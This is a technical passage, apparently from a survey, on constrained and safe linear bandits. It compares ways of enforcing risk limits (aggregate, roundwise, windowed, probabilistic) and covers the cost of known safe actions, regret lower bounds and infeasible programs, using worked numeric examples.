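Over T rounds, an aggregate constraint allows a reward of T/2, while a roundwise constraint allows none. Soft enforcement, which requires only that S_T grow more slowly than T, hardly helps. Each play of the risky action earns 1 and adds 1/2 to S_T, so the total reward must also grow more slowly than T.

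If "risk" here means selling one item from a stock that can serve half of the customers, a limit on every round would needlessly forbid all sales. But the mixture injures half of the people it treats if "risk" means an injury that is certain to happen. Chen and colleagues use a variant in which the harmless action earns a reward of 1/2, and point out that any learner with low regret under the aggregate constraint must keep choosing the harmful action in a fixed share of rounds, however much it has learned.

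A convex action set removes the gain from mixing. Let x̄ be the average of the actions x_1 to x_T, which is in X because X is convex. Because the reward and constraints are linear, θ·x̄ is the average reward and Ax̄ gives the average level of each constraint. If the sequence stays within its limits in total, then Ax̄ ≤ α, so x̄ is feasible. A learner that repeats x̄ earns as much as the original sequence and never breaks a constraint. In the running example, the average of 0 and 1 is 1/2, which is x*. In the two-action problem, the gain would vanish if the learner could play a half-strength action with half the reward and half the risk.

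That assumption can fail in practice. There may be nothing halfway between two surgical procedures, and half a dose may give much less than half the benefit. If half a dose gives more than half the benefit, the argument still works, because the average dose gives at least the average reward.

With a convex action set, offsetting under an aggregate constraint lets the learner find the best action sooner, though it doesn't make that action any better. Information about an action grows with the square of its size, so alternating between 0 and 1 adds 1/2 per round to V_t on average, while repeating 1/2 adds only 1/4.

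### Limits on a random choice

A learner can make any action set convex by choosing at random. In the setting of Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, the learner picks a probability distribution over actions in each round and then draws its action from it. The limit applies to the mean risk of the distribution. In the two-action problem, the learner may toss a fair coin in every round and collect an average of 1/2. With m constraints and a finite list of options, some best distribution uses at most m + 1 of them, so with one constraint the learner needs at most two and can find them without a solver. (Some programs have a feasible distribution but no feasible single action.)

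The method still needs a known safe option, and it uses a pessimistic estimate of each distribution's risk. In their later paper on contextual bandits, Pacchiano and colleagues defend the looser limit, arguing that requiring every action to be safe often makes a learner too conservative and reduces its reward.

Chen and colleagues object that such a distribution is safe only in aggregate, although the constraint nominally applies to every round. With the fair coin, about half of the rounds have a risk of 1. If S_T is the excess of the actions played, it is about T/4. Even the total is less well controlled than under strict alternation, because the numbers of heads and tails can differ by order √T.

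They used simulations to test whether this matters when the best distribution is a single safe option. There were four options, with risks of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and a limit of 0.5. The third option and the unsafe fourth both had a reward of 0.6, so mixing options could not increase the reward. Over 50,000 rounds, the method of Pacchiano and colleagues and an earlier one by Agrawal and Devanur each played the unsafe option at least 8,000 times, while Chen and colleagues' doubly optimistic method played it about 550 times. Each unsafe play exceeds the limit by 0.1, so S_T was at least 800 for each of the first two methods and about 55 for the third. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the first two methods searching over all distributions, which gives them a larger space to explore. Neither of those methods was designed to keep S_T small, but the results show that they can't replace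 a method that limits each action.

One argument for the fair coin is that it gives every patient the same risk, whereas strict alternation puts all the risk on every second patient. If risk is the probability of a side effect, each patient's risk before the toss is exactly 1/2, which is the limit. After the toss, however, the clinic knows which treatment it is about to give, and that treatment may exceed the limit. The disagreement is about whether the limit should hold before or after the toss, which no regret bound can settle.

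### Totals that bind along the way

A limit on the final total lets the learner exceed the per-round allowance c early and make up for it later. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* rules this out by requiring the sum of the actual readings to be at most ct after every round t. The learner can exceed c in a round only by using allowance left over from earlier rounds. If readings had no noise, the alternating learner of the running example would meet this requirement when it starts with action 0 and violate it in round 1 when it starts with action 1.

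Stocks of goods and energy work this way. A factory that produces goods at a constant rate can't sell more than it has in stock, and a satellite can't use energy that its solar panels haven't yet collected. Sometimes it is best to skip a small order to have enough stock for a large one.

The algorithm in the paper skips a round whenever playing could break the limit. A learner that aimed to use exactly c per round would have to skip often, because random variation would keep bringing its running total close to the limit. The algorithm therefore aims slightly below c, which builds up a reserve. With K options, its regret is of order K log T, even though the benchmark has to meet the budget only at the end. Keeping the running total within the limit throughout therefore adds little regret in the long run. But the constant can be very large, because it contains 1/δ³, where δ is the smallest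 difference between any option's mean cost and c. If some option's mean cost is within 0.05 of c, that factor alone is at least 8,000.

A sliding window also limits how long a learner can save slack. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) requires every block of w consecutive actions to belong to a given set. The constraint applies to each round separately when w = 1 and to the whole run when w = T. A window of 30 days would stop a learner from using January's slack in December.

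The averaging argument also applies to windows. Suppose the set of permitted blocks of w actions is convex, and that moving the first action of a permitted block to the end always gives another permitted block. Then the average of all w rotations is permitted, and it consists of the block's average action repeated w times. If the reward is linear or concave, this constant block earns at least as much as the original. So when w divides T, varying the action across rounds earns no more than repeating the best permitted constant action.

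Otherwise, the learner can gain a little at the ends. Suppose actions x lie between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the average over any 10 consecutive rounds must be at most 1/2. In 15 rounds, the learner can play 1 five times, 0 five times and 1 five times, for a total of 10, while repeating 1/2 gives 7.5. The gain is at most the extra reward the learner could earn over the constant action in the leftover rounds, so it doesn't grow with T.

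Under window constraints, the learner may be unable to get from one good action to another, a difficulty that does not arise when the constraint is on each round or on the final total. In an extreme case, all actions in a window must be equal. Because windows overlap, the learner can then never change its first action, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. Hosseini and colleagues assume that the learner can move between any two constant actions in at most τ rounds. Their learner changes its plan only about d·log T times, and its regret is of order d√T + τd + w, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers less than the usual safe bandit problem because the learner knows the window constraint from the start and only has to learn the reward.

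### Violation without cancellation

Price methods offset by design, since each price falls after a safe round and thereby makes a later violation more likely. Pandit and colleagues keep the price but drop its memory. In each round, their learner sets the price from its current estimates alone:

1. If the estimated mean cost is within the limit at a price of zero, use that price.
2. Otherwise, search for the smallest price that brings the estimated cost down to the limit.
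3. If the cost jumps past the limit at that price, mix the distributions from just before and just after the jump so that the estimated cost equals the limit.

The algorithm caps the dual variable at a level that depends on a known lower bound on the available slack, even if these steps would raise it further. With K actions and a linear model in d dimensions, the total violation over T rounds is of order √(dKT), up to logarithmic factors, when safe rounds may not offset unsafe ones. Regret is of the same order divided by the slack.

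They tested the method on a simulated drone, where the learner picks one of six controllers for each flight and the mean overshoot above the target height must be at most 1.75 cm. They also tested it on a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules. Violation was 6 to 9 times lower than for two methods that let safe rounds offset unsafe ones. On the drone, roundwise regret was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88. Some of this advantage comes from how the rival methods start. The weight they put on the constraint starts at zero and takes about 10,000 flights to settle, and more than half of their violation occurs during that time. A better starting weight might therefore close part of the gap.

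"Cancellation-free" means only that a safe round cannot offset an unsafe one. The cost in a round is still a mean over the random choice of action, so the fair coin in the two-action problem counts as no violation. Averaging each action's excess over the limit, with safe actions counted as zero, would give a violation of 1/4 per round. Pandit and colleagues regard that as a different and more pessimistic constraint.

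The main version also averages the cost over the contexts that might arise, so a policy may exceed the limit for heavy drones if it stays below it for light ones. The medical equivalent is harder to defend than the coin example, because a patient whose type always gets the risky treatment doesn't face the same odds as everyone else. A second version applies the limit in every context. It allows contexts to arrive in any order but requires some policy to have slack in each of them.

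The terms "soft" and "hard" don't settle the matter either. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (Bollini, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) defines soft constraints by the sum of positive excesses and hard constraints by safety in every round, but applies both to the random strategy, so tossing the fair coin satisfies even its hard constraint. Its soft measure also adds up each constraint's excess separately and then takes the largest sum. This can be smaller than S_T by a factor of up to m, which is reached when the learner breaks m constraints in turn by equal amounts.

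The benchmark may also be allowed to offset unsafe rounds with safe ones. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* ranks benchmarks by what they are allowed to do. The most powerful has to meet a budget only over the whole run, a weaker one has to meet the limit in expectation in each round, and the weakest may never choose an action that exceeds the limit. In the two-action problem, the first two earn T/2 and the last earns nothing, so a learner that tosses the coin has an expected regret of zero against the first two and −T/2 against the last. The paper lets its learner offset violations between rounds but holds its main benchmark to the limit in every round. Its regret bounds grow like √T against the weakest benchmark. According to Pandit and colleagues, when costs can be negative, the bounds grow like T^(3/4) against a benchmark that meets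 the limit in expectation.

### Limits on the reading itself

Even a limit on each action's mean allows some offsetting, because one patient's low reading balances another's high reading on the same dose. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) instead requires the reading in each round to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − p, where the user chooses p.

In their model, the learner sees a patient's features and picks a dose x. A larger dose raises the side effect and also makes it more variable. In the simplest case, the reading is x·(a + noise), where a is this patient's mean side effect per unit of dose. If κ bounds the scale of the noise, a dose is safe enough when

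x·(a + κ√(2 log(1/p))) ≤ α.

In the running example, where a = 1/2 and α = 1/4, a limit on the mean allows a dose of 1/2, at which symmetric noise would push half of the patients over the limit. With κ = 0.2 and p = 5%, the formula allows a dose of only about 0.25, which halves the benefit. Part of this reduction is needed only because the shape of the noise is unknown. If the noise were known to be normal with standard deviation 0.2, the dose could rise to about 0.30. A probability of 5% per patient still means that up to 50 of 1,000 patients are expected to exceed the limit. To keep the chance that any of the 1,000 exceeds it below 5%, the clinic would have to lower the dose to about 0.18.

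The learner doesn't know a, so it uses the highest plausible value, as other pessimistic methods do. It doesn't need to be given a safe action, because a dose of zero has no effect and no variability in this model. Its regret against the best dose under the same rule is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

If the noise had the same scale at every dose, the rule would be equivalent to an ordinary limit on the mean with a lower α. The rule also adds nothing for a harm that either happens or doesn't, since limiting the probability of the harm already limits its mean. It matters for harms that vary in degree, when stronger actions have less predictable results. Dragazis and Pacchiano give the example of a robot whose faster movements end in a wider range of positions.

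### Which rule fits which harm

Offsetting makes sense when the same person or store bears the cost in every round and only the total matters. Money and stock meet both conditions. Side effects in different patients fail the first. The rules differ in what they allow in the two-action problem:

| Limit applies to | What the learner may do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| total at the end | play the risky action in any half of the rounds | a budget or stock available from the start |
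| total after every round | play it only after saving enough slack | inventory, a battery |
| every window of w rounds | play it in at most half of any w consecutive rounds | rolling caps, harms that fade with time |
| mean of a random choice | toss a fair coin in every round | risks that people accept as a fair lottery |
| mean of each action | play only the harmless action | side effects in separate patients |
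| each reading | play only the harmless action | a single extreme outcome that does the damage |

One application can need several of these limits. A clinical trial, for example, has a fixed supply of a drug, which limits the total used, and must also keep the risk to each patient tolerable.

Writers nevertheless apply different rules to the same application. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* lists clinical trials among its uses and suggests side effects as the cost, so that mild treatments would build up an allowance for harsher ones. Gangrade and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use clinical trials as their main example against letting safe rounds make up for unsafe ones. *A Simple Reduction Scheme* motivates its signed total with advertising budgets and scarce medical resources, which really are sums, but also with labour regulations and safety requirements for language models, where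 a total is harder to justify.

In crowd work, whether a safe round may make up for an unsafe one may depend on who the customer is. Gangrade and colleagues argue that doing one task well does not excuse carelessness on the next, which is convincing if each task has its own customer. But a single buyer of 100,000 image labels may care only about the average error rate.

Whether the learner may rely on random choice also remains unsettled. Pandit and colleagues and Bollini and colleagues still apply their limits to the distribution rather than to each action drawn in 2026, four years after Chen and colleagues objected to the practice. With a convex action set, the learner can avoid the issue by playing the mean of the distribution, but with separate options it must either randomize or accept a lower reward.

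## What a known safe action costs and what it buys

Researchers who require the constraints to hold on every round disagree about what the learner should know at the start. A learner that knows a safe action can satisfy the constraints on every round, but its regret then depends on that action's reward and on how much slack the action leaves in the constraints.

### Why zero violation needs a known safe action

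The learner chooses its first action before it has any data. Suppose a buyer divides image-labelling tasks between two workers. One labels 90% of images correctly and the other 50%, but the buyer doesn't know which is which. Mean accuracy must be at least 80%, so the better worker must get at least three quarters of the tasks. Any first split that meets this requirement if worker 1 is better violates it if worker 2 is better. If the buyer picks the split at random, the first round still violates the requirement at least half the time in one of the two cases.

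Slater's condition holds here, because giving every task to the better worker leaves slack of 10 percentage points. So knowing that a safe split exists isn't enough for the buyer. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" when the constraint applies from the first round.

The unavoidable violation can be small. The buyer would learn from a few batches which worker is better, and the later rounds could all be safe. The impossibility result rules out a guarantee of zero violation, which matters most when a single violation does serious harm.

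### Why the safe action needs slack

A safe action that meets a constraint with equality is almost useless to a learner that must never violate that constraint. One such action is the zero dose in Gangrade and colleagues' example of two drugs, where compound 2 relieves the side effects of compound 1. Suppose the doses must satisfy 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ ≤ 0, so each unit of compound 1 needs at least 1.33 units of compound 2, but the clinic doesn't know these numbers.

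Equal doses of the two compounds break this limit however small they are, because dividing both doses by 100 only divides the excess by 100. The clinic therefore can't test any mixture whose ratio it is unsure about, even in tiny doses.

The same thing happens at any action on the boundary. Suppose the learner moves a fraction σ of the way from the safe action x_s to an untried action x. If x_s meets a constraint with equality and x exceeds it, every such mixture exceeds it too. If x_s has margin M and x could exceed the limit by at most u, the mixture is safe whenever

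σ ≤ M/(M + u).

The information from each round grows with the square of σ. With u = 1 and a margin of 0.25, the learner can move a fifth of the way (σ = 0.2), so 25 such rounds give as much information about the new direction as one round at full strength. With a margin of 0.01, it needs about 10,000 rounds to learn as much. The steps can grow as the learner finds out more, but learning starts very slowly when the margin is small.

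### The price of a small margin

In most regret bounds for hard enforcement, the margin appears in the factor

1 + Δ_s/M,

where Δ_s = θ·(x* − x_s) is the reward gap of the safe action. The ratio comes from mixing in the safe action to cover uncertainty about the constraints, and Gangrade and Saligrama interpret the factor as the price of always being safe.

In the running example, action 0 has a gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0.25, so the factor is 1 + 0.5/0.25 = 3. With the same gap and a margin of 0.01, the factor is 51, which is 17 times as large. Since the bound on average regret per round falls like 1/√T, a learner with the smaller margin needs 17² = 289 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee.

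A small margin makes the factor large when the safe action also earns much less than the optimal one, but it does less harm when the safe action is nearly optimal. Action 0.4 in the running example has a margin of only 0.05, but its gap is 0.1, so the factor is again 3. Every action below 1/2 gives the same factor, because its gap is twice its margin. This ratio of 2 is λ, the rate at which the optimal reward rises as the limit is raised. With a single constraint and a convex action set, an action's gap is at least λ times its margin, so no safe action can bring the factor below 1 + λ.

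#### What the lower bound proves

Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues take a learner that knows the safe action's margin M and its reward r_s, with 0 < r_s < 1, and define

B = max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r_s)/(21M²) ),

where e ≈ 2.718. If T is at least d − 1 and at least 168e·B/(1 − r_s), then for every algorithm that respects the constraint there is a problem on which its regret is at least B.

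The first term comes from ordinary linear bandits. For the second, Pacchiano and colleagues compare two problems with separate options, where the limit applies to the mean of a random choice. One option exceeds the limit by 2M in the first problem and is below it by M in the second. Its mean readings differ by 3M, so telling the problems apart takes a number of plays of that option proportional to 1/M². In the first problem, each of those plays loses reward. In the second, the best strategy uses this option instead of the safe one, so a learner that never tests it has regret proportional to T.

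For r_s = 0.5 and M = 0.01, the second term is about 238, a modest loss over the 217,000 or so rounds that the theorem needs to apply if d is below 30. The bound becomes severe when the margin is tiny relative to T. If M = 5/√T and r_s = 0.5, the second term is T/1,050, so regret must grow in proportion to T.

The theorem shows that regret is at least of order 1/M², an amount that doesn't grow with T. It doesn't show that the √T term must carry a factor of 1/M, because B is the larger of two separate terms. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the quadratic dependence in their lower bound is the best possible.

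This cost arises even though the learner is given the margin M. If the margin is unknown, the method of Pacchiano and colleagues first plays the safe action for between 8 and 32 times log(2T/δ)/M² rounds. With M = 0.01, δ = 0.05, noise of standard deviation 1 and a run of T = 10 million rounds, this takes 1.6 to 6.3 million rounds.

#### Replacing the safe action

A learner can also use a barely safe action to find a better one. Zuo and Stradi do this in their multi-step problem, where the expected cost must stay within its limits in every episode. Their algorithm, MA-OPS (margin-adaptive optimistic policy search), looks for policies that might have a large margin and mixes them with the known safe policy to keep every episode safe. After about 1/(MΓ) episodes, it has a policy whose margin is at least half of Γ, the best available. It then uses this policy as its new safe baseline. Regret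 is of order

√T/Γ + 1/(MΓ),

leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem, and Zuo and Stradi prove a matching lower bound. If M = 0.01, Γ = 0.25 and T = 10,000, both terms are 400. A learner that kept its original policy would have a bound of √T/M = 10,000. These figures ignore constants, so only their relative sizes mean anything.

The result is consistent with Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound. In their hard problems, no option has more slack than the safe one, so Γ = M and 1/(MΓ) becomes 1/M². Zuo and Stradi let an adversary choose the losses, which makes their problem harder in one respect, but they assume finitely many states and actions, so their theorem doesn't cover linear bandits with general action sets.

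### Why every method pays √T somewhere

A known safe action doesn't remove the need to locate the limit precisely. Gangrade and colleagues show this with two versions of the running example. The learner maximises x over 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, subject to ax ≤ 1/4, where a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2. The learner knows κ and the reward, so it only has to find out which value a takes.

Set κ = 1/√T, with T above 16, and let the noise be normal with standard deviation 1. The best action is 1/(2(1 + κ)) if a is high and 1/(2(1 − κ)) if a is low. The midpoint between them is x̄ = 1/(2(1 − κ²)). The proof has five steps:

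1. If a is high, every action at or above x̄ exceeds the limit by at least κ/4.
2. If a is low, every action below x̄ loses at least κ/2 in reward.
3. The mean constraint readings under the two values differ by κx, which is at most κ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data can distinguish two hypotheses, is therefore at most κ²/2 per round. Over T rounds it is at most Tκ²/2 = 1/2.
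4. Let H be the event that the learner plays at or above x̄ in at least half of the rounds. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality says that the probability of H when a is high, plus the probability of not-H when a is low, is at least ½·exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.30.
5. One of these probabilities is therefore at least 0.15. In that case, at least T/2 rounds each cost κ/4 or more, so either the expected S_T when a is high or the expected E_T when a is low is at least 0.15 × (T/2) × (κ/4), which is about √T/53.

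For T = 10,000, κ is 0.01, a is 0.505 or 0.495, and the bound is about 1.9. This is tiny over 10,000 rounds, so the theorem is informative about growth but is little help in predicting losses in practice.

Two simple strategies show that the √T growth rate is right, because each keeps one of the two measures at zero and the other at order √T. A learner that always plays the lower of the two best actions, about 0.495, never breaks the limit, but if a is low, it loses about 0.01 reward per round, or 101 in total. A learner that always plays the higher one, about 0.505, never loses reward, but if a is high, it exceeds the limit by about 0.005 per round, or 50 in total.

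The proof makes no assumption about how the learner picks its actions, so it also covers learners that know a safe action. Action 0 is safe with a margin of 1/4 for both values of a, so knowing that it is safe doesn't help the learner tell the two values apart. Under hard enforcement with δ = 0.05, H has a probability of at most 0.05 when a is high. Not-H then has a probability of at least 0.25 when a is low, and expected regret is at least 0.25 × (T/2) × (κ/2), or about 6.3 for T = 10,000.

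The difficulty here is that after t rounds no learner can locate the limit to within much less than 1/√t. If the learner knew a, it would have nothing left to learn. In most lower bounds for bandits, the difficulty is instead that some wrong action is almost as good as the best one. Here the other corners are easy to rule out, because action 0 loses almost half a unit of reward and action 1 exceeds the limit by almost a quarter. Similar problems exist in any number of dimensions, since known constraints can confine the optimum to a line.

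The argument extends to harm that grows as the excess raised to a power h below 2. Either regret grows at least as fast as √T or total harm grows at least as fast as T^(1 − h/2), so the corresponding bounds for DOSS have the best possible growth, up to logarithmic factors.

Hard-enforcement methods have √T regret, while DOSS, on nondegenerate polytopes, has √T violation instead. A learner without a known safe action can also prioritise low violation over low regret, as OPLP does in the film-recommendation problem, where its violation is logarithmic. A known safe action would reduce that violation to zero but would not change how regret grows with T.

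### Whether a safe action is available

The best reason to assume a known safe action is that most organisations already do something that works. But someone had to discover that action, and according to Gangrade and colleagues, papers on hard enforcement don't account for what that takes. A company with years of records already has this knowledge, but a laboratory combining new compounds has to test for a feasible action in rounds that may be unsafe.

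The assumption of a known safe action is stronger when contexts change. Pacchiano and colleagues require the safe action to be the same vector x_s, with the same mean cost, in every round. But the vector for a standard dose of an antibiotic normally includes features of the patient, so the vector and its risk both change from one patient to the next. The dose may be safe for most patients but dangerous for one with poor kidney function.

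If doing nothing is harmless for everyone, it avoids this problem. Hutchinson and colleagues note that ROFUL and its regret bound extend easily to action sets and limits that change from round to round. Their method relies on the zero action, which stays safe as long as it remains available and the limits stay positive. In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, a dose of zero is always safe. They also derive a range of small positive doses that are safe for everyone from the start, using the assumed bounds on patients' features and on the unknown parameters.

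These models fit an app that can choose to send no notifications or a drug that a doctor can withhold, but not a service that must meet a minimum standard for every customer or the pair of drugs that must balance each other. The last two cases need a safe policy instead, and the learner may not know that policy's margin for a new kind of customer or patient.

### How the two approaches compare

Gangrade and colleagues also ran Safe-LTS on the two-variable problem where DOSS had almost no regret and a total violation of about 800 over 10,000 rounds. The best reward in that problem is 2, and the one unknown constraint is x₂ ≤ 1/2. They gave Safe-LTS the zero action as its known safe action, with a margin of 1/2, and it never broke the constraint.

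The paper gives two figures for the regret of Safe-LTS, 3,000 in the main text and over 7,000 in the appendix. The larger one is more plausible. The appendix also reports that Safe-LTS left total slack of about 3,000, and each unit of x₂ yields 2 units of reward, so the unused slack alone would add about 6,000 to the regret. The main text probably reports the slack as the regret by mistake.

On average, Safe-LTS stayed about 0.3 below a limit of 0.5 and lost about 0.7 of a possible reward of 2 in each round. DOSS exceeded the limit by an average of 0.08. Gangrade and colleagues conclude that DOSS shrinks towards the safe region much faster than Safe-LTS expands to fill it. But lost reward and violation are different harms. Safe-LTS's lost reward was about nine times DOSS's violation, which doesn't favour DOSS if a unit of violation is more than nine times as bad as a unit of lost reward.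 The comparison also covers only one small problem and one pessimistic method.

The table lists the main linear methods and omits logarithmic factors except where regret itself is logarithmic. F is 1 + Δ_s/M, and "cone program" means an optimisation problem with m cone constraints.

| Method | Assumption | Regret E_T | Violation S_T | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bonus (Pacchiano and colleagues) | known safe action | F·d√T | 0 | NP-hard in general, or 2d cone programs with an extra √d in regret |
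| ROFUL | zero action safe, limit α > 0 | d√T/α | 0 | NP-hard in general |
| Safe-LTS | zero action safe, limit α > 0 | F·d^(3/2)√T | 0 | one cone program |
| S-COLTS | known safe action | F·d^(3/2)√T + d²Δ_s/M² | 0 | one linear program |
| DOSS | feasible action | d√T, or d² log² T/G on nondegenerate polytopes | d√T | NP-hard |
| E-COLTS | Slater's condition | F·d^(3/2)√T + d³/M⁴, for the best x with a margin | d^(3/2)√T | at most one linear program |
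| R-COLTS | feasible action | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | about 4·log(t²/δ) linear programs |

The linear programs in the last column assume that X is a polytope. For other convex sets, the learner solves a convex program with linear versions of the unknown constraints.

Methods with a known safe action used to have a computational advantage, as Gangrade and Saligrama knew of no earlier efficient method for soft enforcement. E-COLTS and R-COLTS have largely removed that advantage. Soft enforcement may have a better regret bound even when a safe action is available. Suppose the known safe action has a gap of 0.5 and a margin of 0.01, while another action, which the learner can't identify, has the same gap and a margin of 0.25. The factor F is 51 for S-COLTS and 3 for E-COLTS. Leaving out powers of d and constants, the additive term is 5,000 for S-COLTS and 256 for E-COLTS. But E-COLTS breaks constraints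 along the way. If Zuo and Stradi's search for a better safe policy carried over to linear bandits, a learner under hard enforcement could avoid much of this extra regret.

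## What the feasibility assumption says, and what happens when it fails

Every regret bound so far assumes that some action in X meets all the constraints. In their paper on testing feasibility, Gangrade and colleagues point out that all earlier methods for constrained bandits make this assumption, which they call significant. The learner has to experiment because the risks are poorly understood, yet the theory assumes that some action in X keeps them within their limits.

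Suppose a buyer requires a mean accuracy of 80% from two workers, who label 75% and 60% of images correctly. Even giving every task to the better worker falls 5 percentage points short, so no division of the tasks is feasible, and Γ is −0.05. No algorithm can meet the requirement, so the buyer needs better workers or a lower standard.

The feasibility assumption is hardest to defend for methods that don't need a known safe action. Their advantage is that they work when nobody can name a safe action, but then it is unclear how anyone knows that one exists.

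### When feasibility comes for free

In many applications the learner can do nothing or carry on as before, and either option may guarantee that the linear program is feasible. For budget constraints, the null action guarantees it. According to the DOSS paper by Gangrade and colleagues, most work on aggregate constraints assumes that the zero action is safe. Hard enforcement assumes a known safe action, which is itself feasible, so the program is feasible too. Zhang and colleagues call assuming a known safe action "standard practice" for roundwise constraints, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes a growing body of work that relies on a safe fallback action.

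Neither guarantee always holds. Doing nothing violates a minimum requirement like the buyer's, and an existing practice can stop being feasible if a regulator tightens a limit or a clinic starts treating a different group of patients.

Even when doing nothing is feasible, the guarantee may not be very informative. A clinic wants to know whether any mixture has a worthwhile benefit and tolerable side effects, and the feasibility of a zero dose doesn't answer that question. In the running example, where the learner maximises x subject to x/2 ≤ 1/4, action 0 is feasible, but no feasible action has a reward of at least 0.6. Requiring a reward of at least b adds the linear constraint −θ·x ≤ −b, so whether a program can achieve b is also a question of feasibility.

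### The cost of being wrong

If Γ is negative, the best worst-case slack in X is negative, so every action exceeds some limit by at least |Γ|. Whatever the algorithm does,

S_T ≥ |Γ|T.

Even soft enforcement is then impossible.

If X is convex, offsetting between rounds doesn't help either. The average action x̄ lies in X, so it also exceeds some limit by at least |Γ|. Because the constraints are linear,

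A_T = T · max_i (Ax̄ − α)_i ≥ |Γ|T.

In the running example with X restricted to the interval from 0.6 to 1, Γ is −0.05, so both measures of violation are at least 500 over 10,000 rounds.

The bound on A_T can fail when X isn't convex. Suppose X contains only the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each coordinate has a limit of 0.6:

| Action | First coordinate minus 0.6 | Second coordinate minus 0.6 |
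|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| (0, 1) | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| average of the two | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Neither action is feasible, and Γ is −0.4. But a learner that alternates between them averages (0.5, 0.5), which leaves slack of 0.1 on both limits. After an even number of rounds, A_T is −0.1T while S_T is 0.4T.

Whether this program counts as feasible therefore depends on what the limits apply to. If each action is a job that occupies one of two machines, and neither machine may run more than 60% of the time, alternating between the jobs satisfies both limits. If the coordinates are the risks of two side effects, alternating still exposes every patient to a risk of 1 for one of them, above the limit of 0.6. For aggregate constraints, or limits on the mean of a random choice, the relevant signal level is that of the set of all mixtures of actions, which is +0.1 here.

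### What the algorithms do on an infeasible program

When the linear program is infeasible, a hard-enforcement method has no valid starting point, because the action it assumes to be safe violates a constraint. As long as the confidence sets are correct, the method's pessimistic set contains only feasible actions, so it is empty from the first round.

S-COLTS has a partial safeguard in its first phase, which estimates how much slack the supposedly safe action has in each constraint. This phase ends only when every lower confidence bound on the slack is positive, which can't happen if some true slack is negative and the bounds hold. In that case, S-COLTS keeps playing the action forever, breaking a constraint in every round without reporting a problem.

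#### The optimistic set becomes empty

If the program is infeasible, the optimistic set from which DOSS picks its actions must eventually become empty. Gangrade and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from two facts they prove. While the confidence sets are correct, the excess at the chosen action x_t is at most its noise scale ρ_t(x_t), and the squared noise scales sum to about d² log² T.

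Every action has an excess of at least |Γ|, so DOSS can play x_t only if

ρ_t(x_t) ≥ |Γ|.

After n such rounds, the squared noise scales sum to at least nΓ². This can't exceed about d² log² n, so n is at most about

d²/Γ²,

up to logarithmic factors. By then the set must be empty. The same argument limits the total violation up to that point to about d²/|Γ|, since ρ_t(x_t) ≤ ρ_t(x_t)²/|Γ| in each of these rounds.

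In the running example with actions from 0.6 to 1, the set becomes empty when the lowest plausible value of a rises above 0.25/0.6 ≈ 0.417. With noise of standard deviation 1, δ = 0.05 and an estimate that stays at 1/2, this happens after about 7,000 rounds, when S_T is about 600.

An empty optimistic set is strong evidence that the program is infeasible. If the program is feasible, x* stays in the set as long as the confidence sets are correct, so the set becomes empty with probability at most δ. DOSS doesn't specify what to do when the set is empty, but the obvious response is to stop and report infeasibility. A nonempty set doesn't show that the program is feasible, so confirming feasibility requires a separate test.

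The alarm comes at about the time when infeasibility starts to matter. Even on a feasible program, learning can produce a total violation of about d√T. The violation due to infeasibility, |Γ|T, overtakes this when T is about d²/Γ². In a shorter run, a slightly infeasible program need not lead to more violation than a feasible one.

#### Failed draws and rising prices

When a draw leaves no feasible action, Gangrade and Saligrama's sampling methods use a fallback rule. E-COLTS explores, and R-COLTS repeats its previous action. These rules are meant for unlucky rounds, but if the program itself is infeasible, the learner ends up mostly following them.

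The argument for DOSS shows why. A sampled program can allow an action only if the sampling error at that action could be at least |Γ|. The squares of these possible errors sum to about d³ log² T over the rounds in which the learner plays a solution, so there are at most about d³/Γ² such rounds, up to logarithmic factors. In nearly all later rounds, E-COLTS cycles through its exploratory actions and R-COLTS repeats an old solution.

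Neither method is designed to keep the violation small in that case. If the exploratory action in the running example is 1, E-COLTS exceeds the limit by 0.25 per round, five times the unavoidable amount.

R-COLTS also discards useful evidence that the program is infeasible. Its draws almost never all fail when the program is feasible, so a learner could reasonably stop if they all did. The failure of E-COLTS's single draw is much weaker evidence, because that draw can easily fail early in a run even when the program is feasible.

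Methods that use a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint can cope better. Suppose the learner in the running example knows a, is restricted to actions from 0.6 to 1, and uses a step size of 0.01. An action's score is x − λx/2, where λ is the multiplier, so the learner plays 1 while λ is below 2. Playing 1 exceeds the limit by 0.25 and raises λ by 0.0025 per round on average, so λ reaches 2 after about 800 rounds. The learner then switches to 0.6, the action that exceeds the limit least, and λ keeps rising by 0.0005 per round.

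With any number of constraints and a convex X, the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that some weighted average of the excesses is at least |Γ| at every action. The same weighted average of the dual variables therefore rises by an average of at least |Γ| times the step size per round. A dual variable that keeps rising is a sign that there is no slack, because slack would have kept it below a constant. Capping the dual variables can remove this warning. With a cap of 1 in the example, the learner would play action 1 in every round.

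### Constraints that change over time

When the constraints change between rounds, there is no single linear program whose feasibility can be assumed. Suppose that in the running example a is 0.4 in half of the rounds and 0.6 in the other half. Action 0.5 meets the limit on average, but only actions up to about 0.417 meet it in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the benchmark's total reward is about 833 higher if its action has to meet the limit only on average.

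Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, use both benchmarks. If the constraints are independent draws from a fixed distribution, they require only an action that is feasible on average. If an adversary chooses the constraints, they require an action that is feasible in every round. They cite a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that, in the adversarial case, no algorithm can make both regret and violation grow more slowly than T if the benchmark only has to meet the constraints in total.

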